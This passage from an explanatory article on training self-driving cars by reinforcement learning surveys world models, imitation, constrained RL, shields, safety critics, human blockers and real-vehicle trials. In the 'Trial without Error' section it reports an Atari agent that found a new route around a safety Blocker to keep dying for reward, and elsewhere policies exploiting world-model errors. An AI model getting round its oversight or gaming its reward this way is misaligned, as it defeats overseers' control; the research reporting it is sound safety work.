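2. The world model trains on the stored transitions to predict the next situation, the reward and whether the episode ends.
3. Starting from a stored situation, the policy picks an action, the model predicts the result, the policy picks the next action, and so on. Researchers call such a predicted drive a rollout.
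4. The policy trains on the rollouts as if the car had really driven them.
5. The car drives again under the new policy, and the new transitions correct the model where its predictions were wrong.

On the mountain road, a few falls at one bend might be enough for the model to predict falls at similar bends. The policy could then fall thousands of times in the model's rollouts without wrecking another car.

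The best-known early success was EfficientZero, an Atari-playing system that Weirui Ye and colleagues published in 2021. It uses a learned model to look several moves ahead before it acts. After about two hours of play on each of 26 games, it scored on average roughly twice as much as a human tester who had practised for about as long, though in the median game it was only slightly ahead. The best method in LeCun's 2018 lecture had needed 83 hours on a larger set of games, so the experience required had fallen about fortyfold.

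Looking ahead in a model does not account for all of this saving. In 2023 Max Schwarzer and colleagues reached a similar level with BBF, also in two hours per game. BBF uses a larger network and trains on each stored transition many times, but it doesn't plan or rehearse in a model. It does learn to predict its own future internal states, but only as a side task that helps the network learn.

Think2Drive (2024) brought world models to CARLA, the simulator in which Dosovitskiy and colleagues' RL driver had done so badly. According to *Is Sora a World Simulator?* (2024), a survey of world models, Think2Drive reached expert level in the more demanding second version of CARLA after three days of training on one GPU. *CaRL* (2025) describes a reimplementation that takes a top-down view of the road as input instead of camera images and chooses among 30 actions. Its world model trains on 16 stored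 steps for every new step of driving, whereas Gigaflow's policy used each transition at most three times.

The three days are computing time, so they don't show how much driving the program needed. One copy of CARLA running at 40 frames a second would produce about 10 million steps in that time, as many as Dosovitskiy and colleagues used. If Think2Drive ran several copies at once, it used more. Think2Drive clearly took less calendar time and money to train than the 2017 driver, but it's harder to establish that it needed less experience.

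### Four hours of driving in MetaDrive

In *Dreamer-SAC*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a car for 40,000 steps in the simulator MetaDrive, on a multi-lane road with a series of bends and light traffic. If each simulator frame lasts MetaDrive's standard 0.02 seconds, that is about 4.4 hours of driving. The car had a camera and a distance sensor. It lost 40 points for colliding or leaving the road, either of which ended the episode.

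Dreamer-SAC combines two older methods, DreamerV3 and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). DreamerV3 trains its policy only on rollouts, while SAC has no world model and trains repeatedly on stored transitions. Dreamer-SAC trains its policy on both. The table also includes PPO, the method behind Gigaflow. The distances come from 50 test drives on roads about three times as long as those in training.

| Method | What the policy trains on | Score in training | Average distance in the test |
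|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer-SAC | stored transitions and rollouts | 371 | 321 metres |
| DreamerV3 | rollouts only | 189 | 216 metres |
| SAC | stored transitions | 135 | 95 metres |
| PPO | new transitions, then discarded | 66 | 129 metres |

Dreamer-SAC was the most sample-efficient of the four methods, but it still crashed or left the road about three times per kilometre in the test. It collided once every 640 metres, compared with once every 240 metres for the RL driver in CARLA after 12 days, although that driver had to drive around a whole town. PPO improved slowly, so a longer run might change the ranking. The experiment shows which method learns most in a few hours, but not how many hours any of them would need to learn to drive safely.

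Li and colleagues don't report how many crashes happened during training. Each episode lasted at most 300 steps, so training included at least 133 episodes, and probably many more because early episodes tend to end quickly.

### Whether a rehearsed crash counts

The 40,000 steps exclude most of Dreamer-SAC's training, which uses predicted steps. According to the published algorithm, after each new step the program samples 512 stored steps and predicts five steps ahead from each. Over the whole run, it trains on about 102 million predicted steps, equivalent to 1.3 years of driving, some of which end in predicted crashes.

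There are good reasons not to count these crashes. They harm nobody, and they add no information about the world beyond what the program collected in its 40,000 steps. An engineer who pays for wrecked cars cares only about crashes that wreck a car. LeCun's complaint is also about actual falls off the cliff.

But a rehearsed crash is still a trial that ends in an error, and it takes computing time. Researchers count crashes in CARLA as experience, even though CARLA is also a program that predicts what a car will do. Suppose one learner practises for a trillion steps in a simulator that engineers wrote, and another practises for 100 million steps in a simulator it learned. Comparing the first learner's trillion steps with only the 40,000 that the second took outside its learned simulator exaggerates the difference between them as learners.

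The two numbers should be kept separate because the 40,000 steps measure experience and limit the number of catastrophes, while the 102 million rehearsed steps measure computation. Dreamer-SAC needs less experience and probably causes fewer catastrophes, but it uses more computation. That is a good trade for a real car but often a poor one in a simulator, where experience can be generated quickly. TerraZero, which gives its cars lists of objects instead of images, can generate 102 million steps on one GPU in about 80 seconds.

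### A model that has never seen a crash

A world model trained only on driving on the road has no data about what lies beyond the edge. It may predict that the car will carry on at the same height, because the ground continued everywhere else. This kind of error is dangerous in RL because training favors actions with a high predicted reward, which tends to steer the policy to the places where the model overestimates the reward. If cutting a corner across the drop saves a second in the model, the policy learns to cut the corner. The first real fall then corrects the model. The learner still needs at least one fall for every kind of danger that its model can't infer from other experience.

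The opposite error, predicting a crash on a safe stretch of road, can last longer because the policy avoids that stretch and the car never collects the transitions that would correct the prediction.

Li and colleagues tested their model by using it to predict 512 stored drives, given the same actions. The average error in the predicted reward rose from 0.86 at the first step to 3.70 at the fifth. The model was accurate for ordinary driving, where rewards are close to zero, but it predicted more crashes and departures from the road than happened. The researchers attribute this to the small number of such events in the data.

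DreamerV3 trains only on rollouts, and its problem seems instead to have been overly optimistic predictions. Its car was the fastest of the four, at 40 kilometres an hour, and collided almost twice as often per kilometre as Dreamer-SAC's. Li and colleagues suspect that the policy exploited errors in the model, but they didn't test this directly.

Dreamer-SAC scored 371 with five-step rollouts and 286 with 20-step rollouts, because errors add up over longer rollouts. With no rollouts it scored −3, as the car had learned to avoid crashes by standing still.

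### Why copying careful drivers is not enough

Another way to avoid starting from nothing is to copy people, but recordings of careful drivers rarely show how to recover from a mistake.

Suppose a policy trained to copy human drivers makes a steering error once in 10,000 steps and can't recover, because no human in its data was ever in that position. On a drive of 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds, it has about a 10 per cent chance of leaving the human's path. If it does, it spends half the drive off the path on average, so the average over all drives is about 50 steps off the path. A policy that made errors just as often but recovered in one step would average 0.1 steps. Without recovery, the expected time off the path grows roughly with the square of the drive's length, as long as errors remain rare.

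*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* includes an example similar to LeCun's cliff. The researchers started two policies near the edge of a road, where staying on it required a slow, careful turn. The policy trained by copying people didn't steer enough and drifted off. The policy trained in self-play, which had been in such positions many times, slowed down and turned back into its lane.

RL can supply the practice that imitation lacks, and Yiren Lu and colleagues at Waymo combined the two in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022). Their policy trained on more than 100,000 miles of human driving and earned reward both for matching the human and for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Imitation alone already worked well in easy scenes, but the combined method reduced failures by 38 per cent in the hardest ones. This made the finished policy safer, but training still required around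 4,000 hours of recordings, assuming an average speed of 25 miles an hour.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

Later researchers reversed the proportions, using RL for most of the training and a little human data to steer it. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how little human data is enough. Policies trained only with copies of themselves can behave in ways that people don't expect, and Gigaflow countered this with a detailed reward and many random variations. Cornelisse and colleagues instead used a simple reward of 1 point for reaching the destination and minus 1 for a collision or leaving the road.

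They first trained a small network, the anchor, to copy 30 minutes of human driving from Waymo's recordings. Then they trained a new policy with PPO and self-play and added a penalty for departing from the anchor. In a situation $o$, the penalty is proportional to

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_a \tau(a \mid o)\,\log\frac{\tau(a \mid o)}{\pi(a \mid o)}$$

where $\tau$ is the probability that the anchor gives to action $a$, and $\pi$ is the probability that the policy gives to it. Suppose there are only two actions and the anchor brakes with probability 0.8. If the policy brakes with probability 0.7, the sum is 0.03. If it brakes with probability 0.1, the sum is 1.36. The anchor gives an opinion in every situation the policy gets into, including ones that no human in the recordings met. Its advice there may be poor, but the reward can overrule it.

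The researchers tested each policy in 10,000 nine-second scenes, in which the other road users followed their recorded paths. They compared each policy with SMART, a leading imitation method.

| Training | Human driving copied | Scenes with an at-fault collision | Scenes in which the car left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |
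| Self-play | none | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |

With 30 minutes of recordings, the anchored policy caused fewer than half as many collisions as the imitation policy trained on 52 days of them. In a related comparison, 23 per cent of the collisions caused by the pure self-play policy were above 15 miles an hour, compared with 2 per cent for an anchored policy. Serious injury becomes much more likely above that speed. The pure self-play policy finished an episode in 38 steps on average, while the anchored policies took 64.

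The anchor also more than doubled the share of scenes in which the car left the road, from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent. Added together, the collision and off-road rates fell from 2.7 to 2.1 per cent, a much smaller improvement than the fall in collisions alone. In the 200 most difficult scenes, anchored policies still caused collisions in 2 to 3 per cent of cases. The other road users were replayed from recordings and couldn't react to the car, and Cornelisse and colleagues say they don't know how well the results carry over to real roads.

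The 30 minutes of human recordings also don't replace any trial and error. Both kinds of self-play used 20 billion transitions, or 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer GPU. Both also started each scene from positions and destinations in Waymo's recordings, which aren't counted in the 30 minutes. The approach reduces the human recordings needed by a factor of 2,500 compared with the imitation policy, and it takes less effort to design a reward. The paper doesn't report the number of crashes during training.

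Earlier attempts used less simulation or more human data. A 2024 precursor by Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained on 140 million transitions because its simulator ran at only 2,000 steps a second. *SPACeR* (2025) used a large model as its anchor, and Cornelisse and colleagues note that this model was trained on Waymo's entire dataset of about 500,000 scenes.

### Learning to drive before learning to see

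Many car makers want one network that turns camera images into a path, but such a network is too large to train affordably by RL alone. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* therefore divides the work between a teacher and a student.

The teacher is a small network of 2.7 million parameters that receives exact positions. It trained in self-play for 25 billion steps, following Gigaflow's method. The student is a much larger network that receives images from Gigapixel, a fast simulator that draws cars as boxes and traffic lights as small spheres. Students control all the vehicles. The teacher continues from each situation they get into, including their mistakes, in a separate copy of the simulator, and the student learns to output the path the teacher took. This is a form of DAgger, a method that Stéphane Ross and colleagues published in 2011 to solve the problem that policies trained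 by copying can't recover from their mistakes.

In a test with a small image network, this method reached a set driving score in roughly 3,000 times fewer steps than RL from images, not counting the teacher's 25 billion steps. The total experience is therefore still huge, but most of it comes from steps that take very little compute, so the method mainly reduces compute.

To teach the student what real streets look like, the researchers paired real photographs with Gigapixel drawings of the same scenes and retrained only the part of the network that processes images. They tested it in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets from camera recordings and scores driving out of 100. A student that had copied recorded human driving in Gigapixel scored 18.6. One that had learned from the teacher while driving among recorded traffic scored 30.1, and one that had learned among other students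 scored 33.2. Most of the gain therefore came from practice in situations created by the student's own mistakes. Gigapixel leaves out debris, unusual obstacles and weather, and the teacher sometimes reacts to a car that the student can't see.

*DriveZero* (2026), from a team at the car maker Xiaomi, also divides training between a teacher and a student, but never puts the student in a simulator. The teacher trained with PPO in 196,608 simulated worlds at once on 96 GPUs, in about 21 hours. The settings imply that each world ran for 110 steps before each of the 2,400 updates, which would total 52 billion transitions, or about 330 years of driving. The student then learned from camera images of 100,000 recorded scenes to output the path the teacher would have taken in each one.

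On NAVSIM, a widely used test built from recorded scenes, the student scored 94.8 out of 100, the same as the human drivers in the recordings. With 237,000 additional simulated scenes, it scored 95.3. The student gained its points by making faster progress, and the human drivers had no collisions by the test's measure, so the higher score doesn't mean that it drives better than a person.

The Xiaomi team also trained the same student on human paths, and it scored 93.9, compared with 93.6 when trained on the RL teacher's paths. Training on the teacher's paths gave the better result only when the team had the teacher generate paths to other destinations from the same starting point, which raised the score to 94.4. A trained policy can generate any number of these alternatives, but a recording contains only the path the driver took.

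Because this student learns only from recorded positions, it should have the same weakness as a policy that copies people. The results fit this, since adding simulated scenes raised the score from 60.8 to 69.1 in a harder test that moves the car away from its recorded position, but slightly lowered the score in tests from the original positions. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) depends even less on recordings. Its teacher trains in TerraZero on real maps, but the simulator generates the starting positions, destinations and traffic.

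### A first test of LeCun's remedy on driving

All these teachers learned by crashing in a simulator. LeCun proposes to avoid that stage with a type of world model called a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it, and predicts the next embedding rather than the full next image. LeCun argues that this lets the model ignore details that nobody can predict, such as the movement of leaves.

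Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, tested such models on driving in *AD-E2E-JEPA*. They trained their model on up to 70 hours of video from cars driven by people, along with each car's movements. The training involved no reward, trial and error or crashes. To plan, the model takes the last two seconds of video and a goal image, predicts where each of 256 possible paths would lead over the next four seconds, and picks the path whose final embedding is closest to that of the goal.

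For goals about 20 metres away, the chosen path ended 4.0 metres from the right place on average. Choosing from 8,192 paths reduced the error to 2.8 metres but increased planning time from 0.8 to 18 seconds. Two earlier models of the same kind needed more than 90 seconds per scene with 256 paths.

This result leaves a large gap in the evidence for the remedy, because the goal image is the real photograph that the car took four seconds later. The model is therefore given the human driver's later position and only has to work out how to get there. A car on the road has no such photograph, so something else would have to decide where it is safe to be. Zhu and colleagues chose this set-up to measure the model's predictions separately from any driving policy.

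Even with this help, the planner scored 72.9 out of 100 on a version of NAVSIM that includes safety, and 86.5 without the safety terms. It picks whichever path seems to end at the right view, even one through a parked car, because nothing in its method penalises collisions. Zhu and colleagues also reused part of the world model in an ordinary imitation policy, which scored 85.4 with safety included and without information about the future. The same policy scored 80.2 without the pretrained part, so the world model had learned something useful for driving.

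The method used seventy hours of experience, close to what a British learner needs, and nobody crashed. The model had a head start, though, from DINOv3, an image network already trained on more than a billion pictures. The experiment also didn't include a cliff. The model learned from people who stayed on the road, and the researchers didn't test whether it can predict what happens to a car that leaves the road.

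## Experiments that reduce crashes during training

The Gigaflow paper reports how rarely the policy crashed once trained, but not how often it crashed during training. An experiment can produce a safe policy without a safe training process, or the reverse, but a car that learns on a real road needs both.

### A fine that rises until the crash rate is low enough

The simplest way to discourage crashes is to subtract points for them, as on the mountain road. But an engineer who sets the penalty before training can't tell how often the finished car will crash. If the penalty is too small, the car drives recklessly, and if it is too large, the car may never learn to move. In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed stating safety as a limit, separate from the reward. The program then has to solve

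$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 if something unsafe happens at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is the average number of unsafe steps per episode that the engineer accepts. Researchers call this constrained RL. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains it with a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The engineer chooses an acceptable collision rate, rather than choosing the fine as in ordinary RL, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

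The usual algorithm is the Lagrangian method. It trains the policy to maximise $J_r - \lambda(J_c - d)$, where $J_r$ is the average reward per episode, $J_c$ the average number of unsafe steps and $\lambda$ the fine. After each batch of driving it also adjusts the fine:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big)$$

Suppose the limit $d$ is 25, the fine is 0.5 and the step size $\eta$ is 0.01. If the latest episodes average 60 unsafe steps, the fine rises by 0.35 to 0.85. If a later batch averages 20, the fine falls by 0.05.

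This means the engineer doesn't have to guess the penalty, but the program still learns by doing unsafe things. The penalty rises only after the policy has exceeded the limit. The limit is also an average, so a policy with 24 unsafe steps in every episode satisfies it. An engineer could set $d$ to zero for an outcome that must never happen, but that would not prevent the first few cases.

### What Safety Gym measured

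Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym, a set of simulated obstacle courses, to compare such methods. A robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box without entering danger zones or touching certain objects, whose positions change every episode. The robot is a simple point, a small car or a four-legged robot. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, with a limit of 25 unsafe steps. The point and the car trained for 10 million steps and the four-legged robot for 100 million.

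The table gives averages over 18 courses, scaled so that ordinary PPO, which ignored safety, equals 100. TRPO is an older, related algorithm, and CPO recalculates the penalty from scratch at each update.

| Method | Reward | Excess over the limit at the end of training | Rate of unsafe steps over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 24 | 3 | 25 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 33 | 2 | 27 |
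| CPO | 78 | 59 | 65 |

By the end of training, the Lagrangian methods had removed about 97 per cent of the excess over the limit, but over all of training they still had about a quarter as many unsafe steps as PPO. They also lost at least two thirds of the reward. When PPO was combined with the Lagrangian method, the four-legged robot stayed close to the limit but earned almost no reward.

Ray and colleagues don't count the unsafe steps that came before a policy first met the limit, but their standard for a safe training run gives a sense of the scale. A run can average up to 25 unsafe steps per episode and still pass, which allows 250,000 over 10 million steps. These aren't all separate crashes, because a robot that stays in a danger zone for 50 steps adds 50 to the count. Ray and colleagues also doubt that model-free methods without a replay buffer can make training much safer, because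 these methods must keep having unsafe events to learn about them.

*GUARD* (2023) built a benchmark on top of Safety Gym. In a more recent test in simulated driving, the Lagrangian method did much worse than a simple rule.

### A rule that blocks the action

A shield checks each action the policy proposes before the car takes it, and either allows it or makes the program choose another. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a car in CARLA with a shield based on stopping distances. Every eighth of a second, the car can speed up, keep its speed, slow down or change lane.

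Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second behind another travelling at 5, and both can brake at 6 metres per second squared. The car needs 8.3 metres to stop, plus 1.25 metres for a reaction time of an eighth of a second, while the one in front needs 2.1 metres. The gap therefore has to be more than about 7.5 metres. If it is only 7, the shield stops the car from speeding up or keeping the same speed. It lets the car slow down if the car behind is far enough away, and change lane if both neighbouring cars in the next lane are far enough away.

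The policy still has to learn which of the permitted actions is best. Yan and colleagues use up to 11 small networks for this, each with a different set of possible actions. When the shield rejects an action, a network that can't choose that action takes over.

Unlike most driving studies, this one reports the training collision-free rate, the share of training episodes without a collision. The table gives this rate for four methods, along with the new method's test result. The earlier shield checks the actions for safety, starting with the best rated, and takes the first that passes. In the "forced" scenes, cars in the next lane sometimes cut in when the learner comes close.

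| Scene | Plain RL | Lagrangian | Earlier shield | New shield | New shield, in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 0% | 89.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Joining the motorway | 0% | 84.6% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Leaving the motorway | 0% | 18.6% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Two lanes, forced | 0% | 79.2% | 75.5% | 100% | 92.9% |
| Joining, forced | 4.7% | 5.7% | 36.4% | 100% | 95.4% |
| Leaving, forced | 0% | 43.1% | 19.9% | 100% | 92.7% |

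These figures give a rough count of crashes. Training lasted 500,000 steps, or about 17 hours of driving, and each episode ended after a collision or 320 steps. Each learner therefore had at least 1,560 episodes, and plain RL crashed in nearly all of them in five of the six scenes. LeCun's "thousands" of crashes is about right for plain RL, which drove for less time than his teenager. The Lagrangian learner had at least 160 collisions in the easiest scene and more than 1,400 in the hardest.

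When joining the motorway, plain RL crashed in nearly every training episode, yet its finished policy avoided collisions in 97 per cent of test episodes. A low crash rate in testing therefore doesn't mean that there were few crashes in training. Random exploration may account for many of the training crashes, as it does for the learner that walks along the cliff edge in the textbook example.

In ordinary traffic, the earlier shield did almost as well as the new one, so a basic check is enough to prevent nearly all the crashes. But the conditions were easy. The simulator gave the car the exact position and speed of nearby cars, and its own speed was limited to 36 kilometres an hour, which is very slow for a motorway. When other cars cut in, 5 to 7 per cent of test episodes ended in a collision, and 13 per cent did on a wider road. Training in the same kind of traffic caused no collisions,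 which is odd because the same rule should protect the car during testing too.

The details of the rule also have to be right. When Yan and colleagues removed the part of their system that, among other things, works out which lanes a car occupies while changing lanes, the collision-free rate during training in the forced two-lane scene fell from 100 per cent to zero.

### A critic trained on earlier accidents

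An engineer can write a formula for stopping distance, but not for every danger a robot might meet. Before the robot starts its task, *Recovery RL* (2020) uses recorded safety violations to train a safety critic, a network that estimates the risk that an action will lead to a violation. A task policy, trained only to earn reward, then shares control with a recovery policy, trained only to return the robot to safety.

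On the mountain road, the threshold might be a risk of 20 per cent. If the task policy selects a right turn and the critic estimates the risk at 35 per cent, the recovery policy steers instead. Lipton and colleagues' fear model makes a similar prediction but only changes the learner's score, so the learner can still drive over the edge.

The researchers compared this method with five others that combined the task and safety in a single objective, using six simulated tasks and a physical robot that had to avoid obstacles. *Recovery RL* reports a trade-off between successes and violations that was 2 to 20 times better in simulation and 3 times better on the robot. A better trade-off means fewer violations for the same success, but violations can still occur. The critic also needs a record of violations before it can start, so those accidents must already have happened or someone must stage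 them.

### A person who blocks the worst actions

A person can recognise many dangers without a formula or a set of recorded accidents. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an RL program play Atari games for about four and a half hours. Whenever the program was about to do something catastrophic, the person blocked the action, substituted a safe one and gave the program a penalty. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to copy these decisions, and it replaced the person for the rest of training.

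Losing a life in Atari harms nobody, so the researchers chose events to treat as catastrophes.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Without oversight | With a person, then the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own barriers | More than 10,000 | 0 |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | More than 10,000 (5 per 1,000 frames) | 0.1 per 1,000 frames |

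The learners with blocking improved faster and scored higher than a comparison group that received the same penalties but could carry out any action.

That comparison group never stopped causing catastrophes, even in Pong, where the penalty was larger than anything the program could win. To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a trained Pong player still tried to enter the forbidden zone with the Blocker in place, and found 12 attempts per 1,000 episodes. Removing the random element from its choices did not lower the rate. Stopping the network from learning further lowered it to 3, and making both changes lowered it to zero. The player was forgetting what it had learned, as Lipton and colleagues' DQN did, so Saunders and colleagues never switch the Blocker off.

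Road Runner shows how a learner can get around a safeguard. The program can score more by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level than by going on to the harder second level. The first version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the corner and waited there for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker's training data probably contained nothing like this, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate to a twentieth.

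More recent work reduces how much a person has to watch. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), an earlier method called RLIF gives the learner a negative reward each time a human starts to intervene, so it learns from a near miss without a crash. *UniIntervene++* itself trains a second program to oversee robots learning in the physical world. This program decides when to intervene, what to do and when to hand back control, while a person stays ready to take over.

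### A model that recognises danger in a picture

Vision-language models, which handle both images and text, have learned from the internet what a pedestrian stepping off the kerb looks like. In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) used this knowledge to lower a car's reward before a collision. They trained the car in a CARLA town with 20 other cars and 60 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

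The reward takes shape in four steps:

1. CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a sentence, compares a view from above with a description of a clear road and a description of a crash.
2. A fast detector searches the front camera's picture for people, bicycles, motorcycles and animals.
3. If it finds any, a larger model looks at the last few frames and describes the danger, for example a pedestrian crossing ahead. CLIP then scores the camera picture against this description.
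4. The combined score sets a target speed. A score of −0.1 or lower means stop, 0.2 or higher means full speed, and 0.05 means half speed.

The car gets the most reward when it drives at the target speed, so it loses reward for speeding towards a pedestrian even if it doesn't hit them. Vision-language models take half a second to two seconds to respond, which is too slow for steering a car, but they are needed only during training.

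Huang and colleagues compared their reward with 11 others. The table gives five results from the end of training.

| Source of the reward | Episodes with a collision | Collisions per kilometre | Distance per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DriveVLM-RL* | 19% | 1.6 | 1,347 metres |
| CLIP with two fixed sentences | 41% | 1.5 | 807 metres |
| CLIP with descriptions of danger only | 6% | 61 | 111 metres |
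| Formula written by a language model | 93% | 0.8 | 1,284 metres |
| Formula written by experts | 29% | 2.7 | 561 metres |

The new method did well on the percentage of episodes with a crash, but per kilometre it crashed about as often as the older CLIP method and twice as often as the formula written by a language model. The car that crashed in only 6 per cent of episodes hardly moved. The percentages also appear to cover only the last 100 episodes, so they don't show how many crashes happened over the whole of training.

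Huang and colleagues do report a total for one experiment, in which they removed the penalty for collisions and let the car drive on after hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. With the new reward, the car had about 476 such collisions during training, compared with 608 for the older CLIP method and 556 for a reward based on smooth driving that used no vision-language model. The new method's total varied so much between its three runs (standard deviation 176) that the difference could be due to chance.

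A model that can describe a pedestrian in the road therefore did little to prevent collisions during training. The policy still had to learn when to brake and how hard. The reward seems to have had more effect on the finished policy. With the normal penalty, the policy's test collisions averaged under 2 kilometres an hour, compared with 10 for the older CLIP method. But in four unfamiliar towns it completed only about 6 per cent of its routes.

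### What knowledge of danger costs

All these methods except the Lagrangian method need someone to supply knowledge of what is dangerous, in the form of a rule, a record of accidents, a person's judgement or a pretrained model. The Lagrangian method learns from its own unsafe steps instead.

In the experiments, supplying this knowledge took little effort compared with the crashes it prevented. A formula for stopping distance prevented at least 1,560 collisions in each ordinary motorway scene, and about four hours of one person's time prevented more than 10,000 catastrophes in Pong. The knowledge also carries over to new learners. The Blocker from Pong worked without an error on several other programs, including one that Saunders and colleagues had first rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. Ray and colleagues similarly argue that rules can carry over between tasks, since a robot should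 avoid hitting people whatever it is building.

The cost rises steeply when catastrophes are rare. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person has to watch as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per observation, $\rho$ the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ the number of attempts that the classifier needs as examples. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives 4.4 hours. Once the program had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from such a program would take 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, the researchers estimate at least a year.

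If 120 attempted crashes were enough to train a car's classifier, which is very optimistic for real traffic, a beginner that attempts one crash in every hundred 25-second episodes would supply them in 83 hours. A better driver that attempts one in every 10,000 episodes would need 8,300 hours, or about four years of full-time supervision. A program that learns to drive from less experience can therefore need more supervision, because it stops making the mistakes the classifier learns from sooner. Saunders and colleagues suggest training a program in simulation to seek out catastrophes, so that the classifier gets its examples quickly.

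A person watching a car also has less time to react. Saunders and colleagues slowed the games down, which isn't possible on a real road. They chose only catastrophes that a single action at the last moment could prevent. If a car is approaching a bend too fast, the person or the classifier would have to step in several seconds earlier, when the car is still well inside its lane and its speed is the only sign of danger.

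## Trials in which real vehicles learned by trial and error

Engineers can give a safety driver more time to react by limiting the car's speed. Wayve, a British company, did this in 2018 when it trained a small electric car to follow a lane with a safety driver on board. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) presents this as the first use of deep RL, or RL with neural networks, on a full-sized autonomous car. In 2007, Martin Riedmiller and colleagues had already used RL to teach a real car to follow a GPS route in an area without obstacles.

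### A driver who takes over before the crash

Wayve's car was a two-seat Renault Twizy weighing 500 kilograms, and it was trained on 250 metres of private road. The program received the car's speed, its steering angle and the picture from one camera, and chose a new steering angle and a target speed. The reward was the car's forward speed, so the total for an episode depended on how far the car drove. The episode ended when the safety driver took over or the car exceeded 10 kilometres an hour. Leaving the lane carried no penalty, but the program lost the reward it would have earned by driving on.

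The algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), uses two networks. One is a critic, which rates actions as Q-learning does, by moving each rating towards

$$r + \gamma\,(1-d)\,Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

Here $d$ is 1 if the episode has just ended and 0 otherwise. Q-learning would search for the best-rated action in the next situation, which is impractical when the steering angle can take any value. DDPG instead uses the action chosen by the other network, the actor $\pi$, and trains the actor to choose actions that the critic rates highly. To explore, the program added random noise to the actor's choices. Noise that varied more would have covered more situations but been harder for the safety driver to anticipate.

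Kendall and colleagues tried DDPG with the full camera image and with a compressed version. To compress the image, they trained a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one reduces a picture to a short list of numbers and the other redraws the picture from that list. This training needs no reward, and they used pictures from five episodes of random driving. DDPG then only had to learn how to drive based on the short list.

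| Policy | Training episodes | Distance in training | Training time | Takeovers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | none | none | none | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | none | none | none | 11 |
| DDPG, full image | 35 | 299 metres | 37 minutes | 1 |
| DDPG, compressed image | 11 | 196 metres | 15 minutes | 0 |

These are the best results for each version, so a typical run may have taken longer. Press reports such as New Atlas' *AI Algorithm Teaches a Car to Drive From Scratch in 20 Minutes* (2018) gave rounder figures of 20 minutes and fewer than 20 trials. The car was moving for only a small part of that time. At 10 kilometres an hour, 196 metres takes 70 seconds, and at half that speed less than two and a half minutes. Most of the rest went to updating the networks, which took about 25 seconds after an episode, and putting the car back in its lane.

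This was model-free learning, the kind LeCun criticises, and it needed about a dozen takeovers, whereas he predicts thousands of falls. But the task was very easy. A car that drove straight ahead needed only 11 takeovers to cover the whole road. The team had also chosen the algorithm's settings in a simulator of country roads, and the 15 minutes don't include the practice there.

The car didn't have to handle junctions or traffic, or find its way to a destination. When another driver wanted to use the road, the team could end the episode and restore the program to its state before the episode began, so the program learned nothing from the encounter. Driving 250 metres without a takeover is also weak evidence of reliability. A car that needed a takeover every 83 metres on average would still have about a 5 per cent chance of covering that distance without one.

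Takeovers become rarer as the car improves, so Kendall and colleagues expect the same problem that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had calculated for crashes. A year later, according to New Atlas, Wayve's car could drive short distances on unfamiliar British roads after 20 hours of experience, the same figure LeCun gives for a teenager learning to drive.

### A drone that crashed 11,500 times

A small drone can hit a wall and be flying again seconds later. For *Learning to Fly by Crashing* (Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta, 2017), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University crashed one 11,500 times in 20 indoor places over 40 hours of flying. They wanted crashes because human pilots avoid obstacles, so recordings of their flights don't show the view from a drone just before it hits something.

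The drone was a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a hobby model with a hull protecting its rotors. It took off, flew straight in a random direction until it hit something, then returned to its starting point and chose another direction. An accelerometer detected each impact. The program labelled the first pictures from each flight as safe to keep flying and the last ones as unsafe, and ignored those in between. An image network already trained on ordinary photographs then learned to tell the two groups apart. In a second round, this network steered the drone, so it crashed only where the network was wrong. The researchers added these harder cases to the data.

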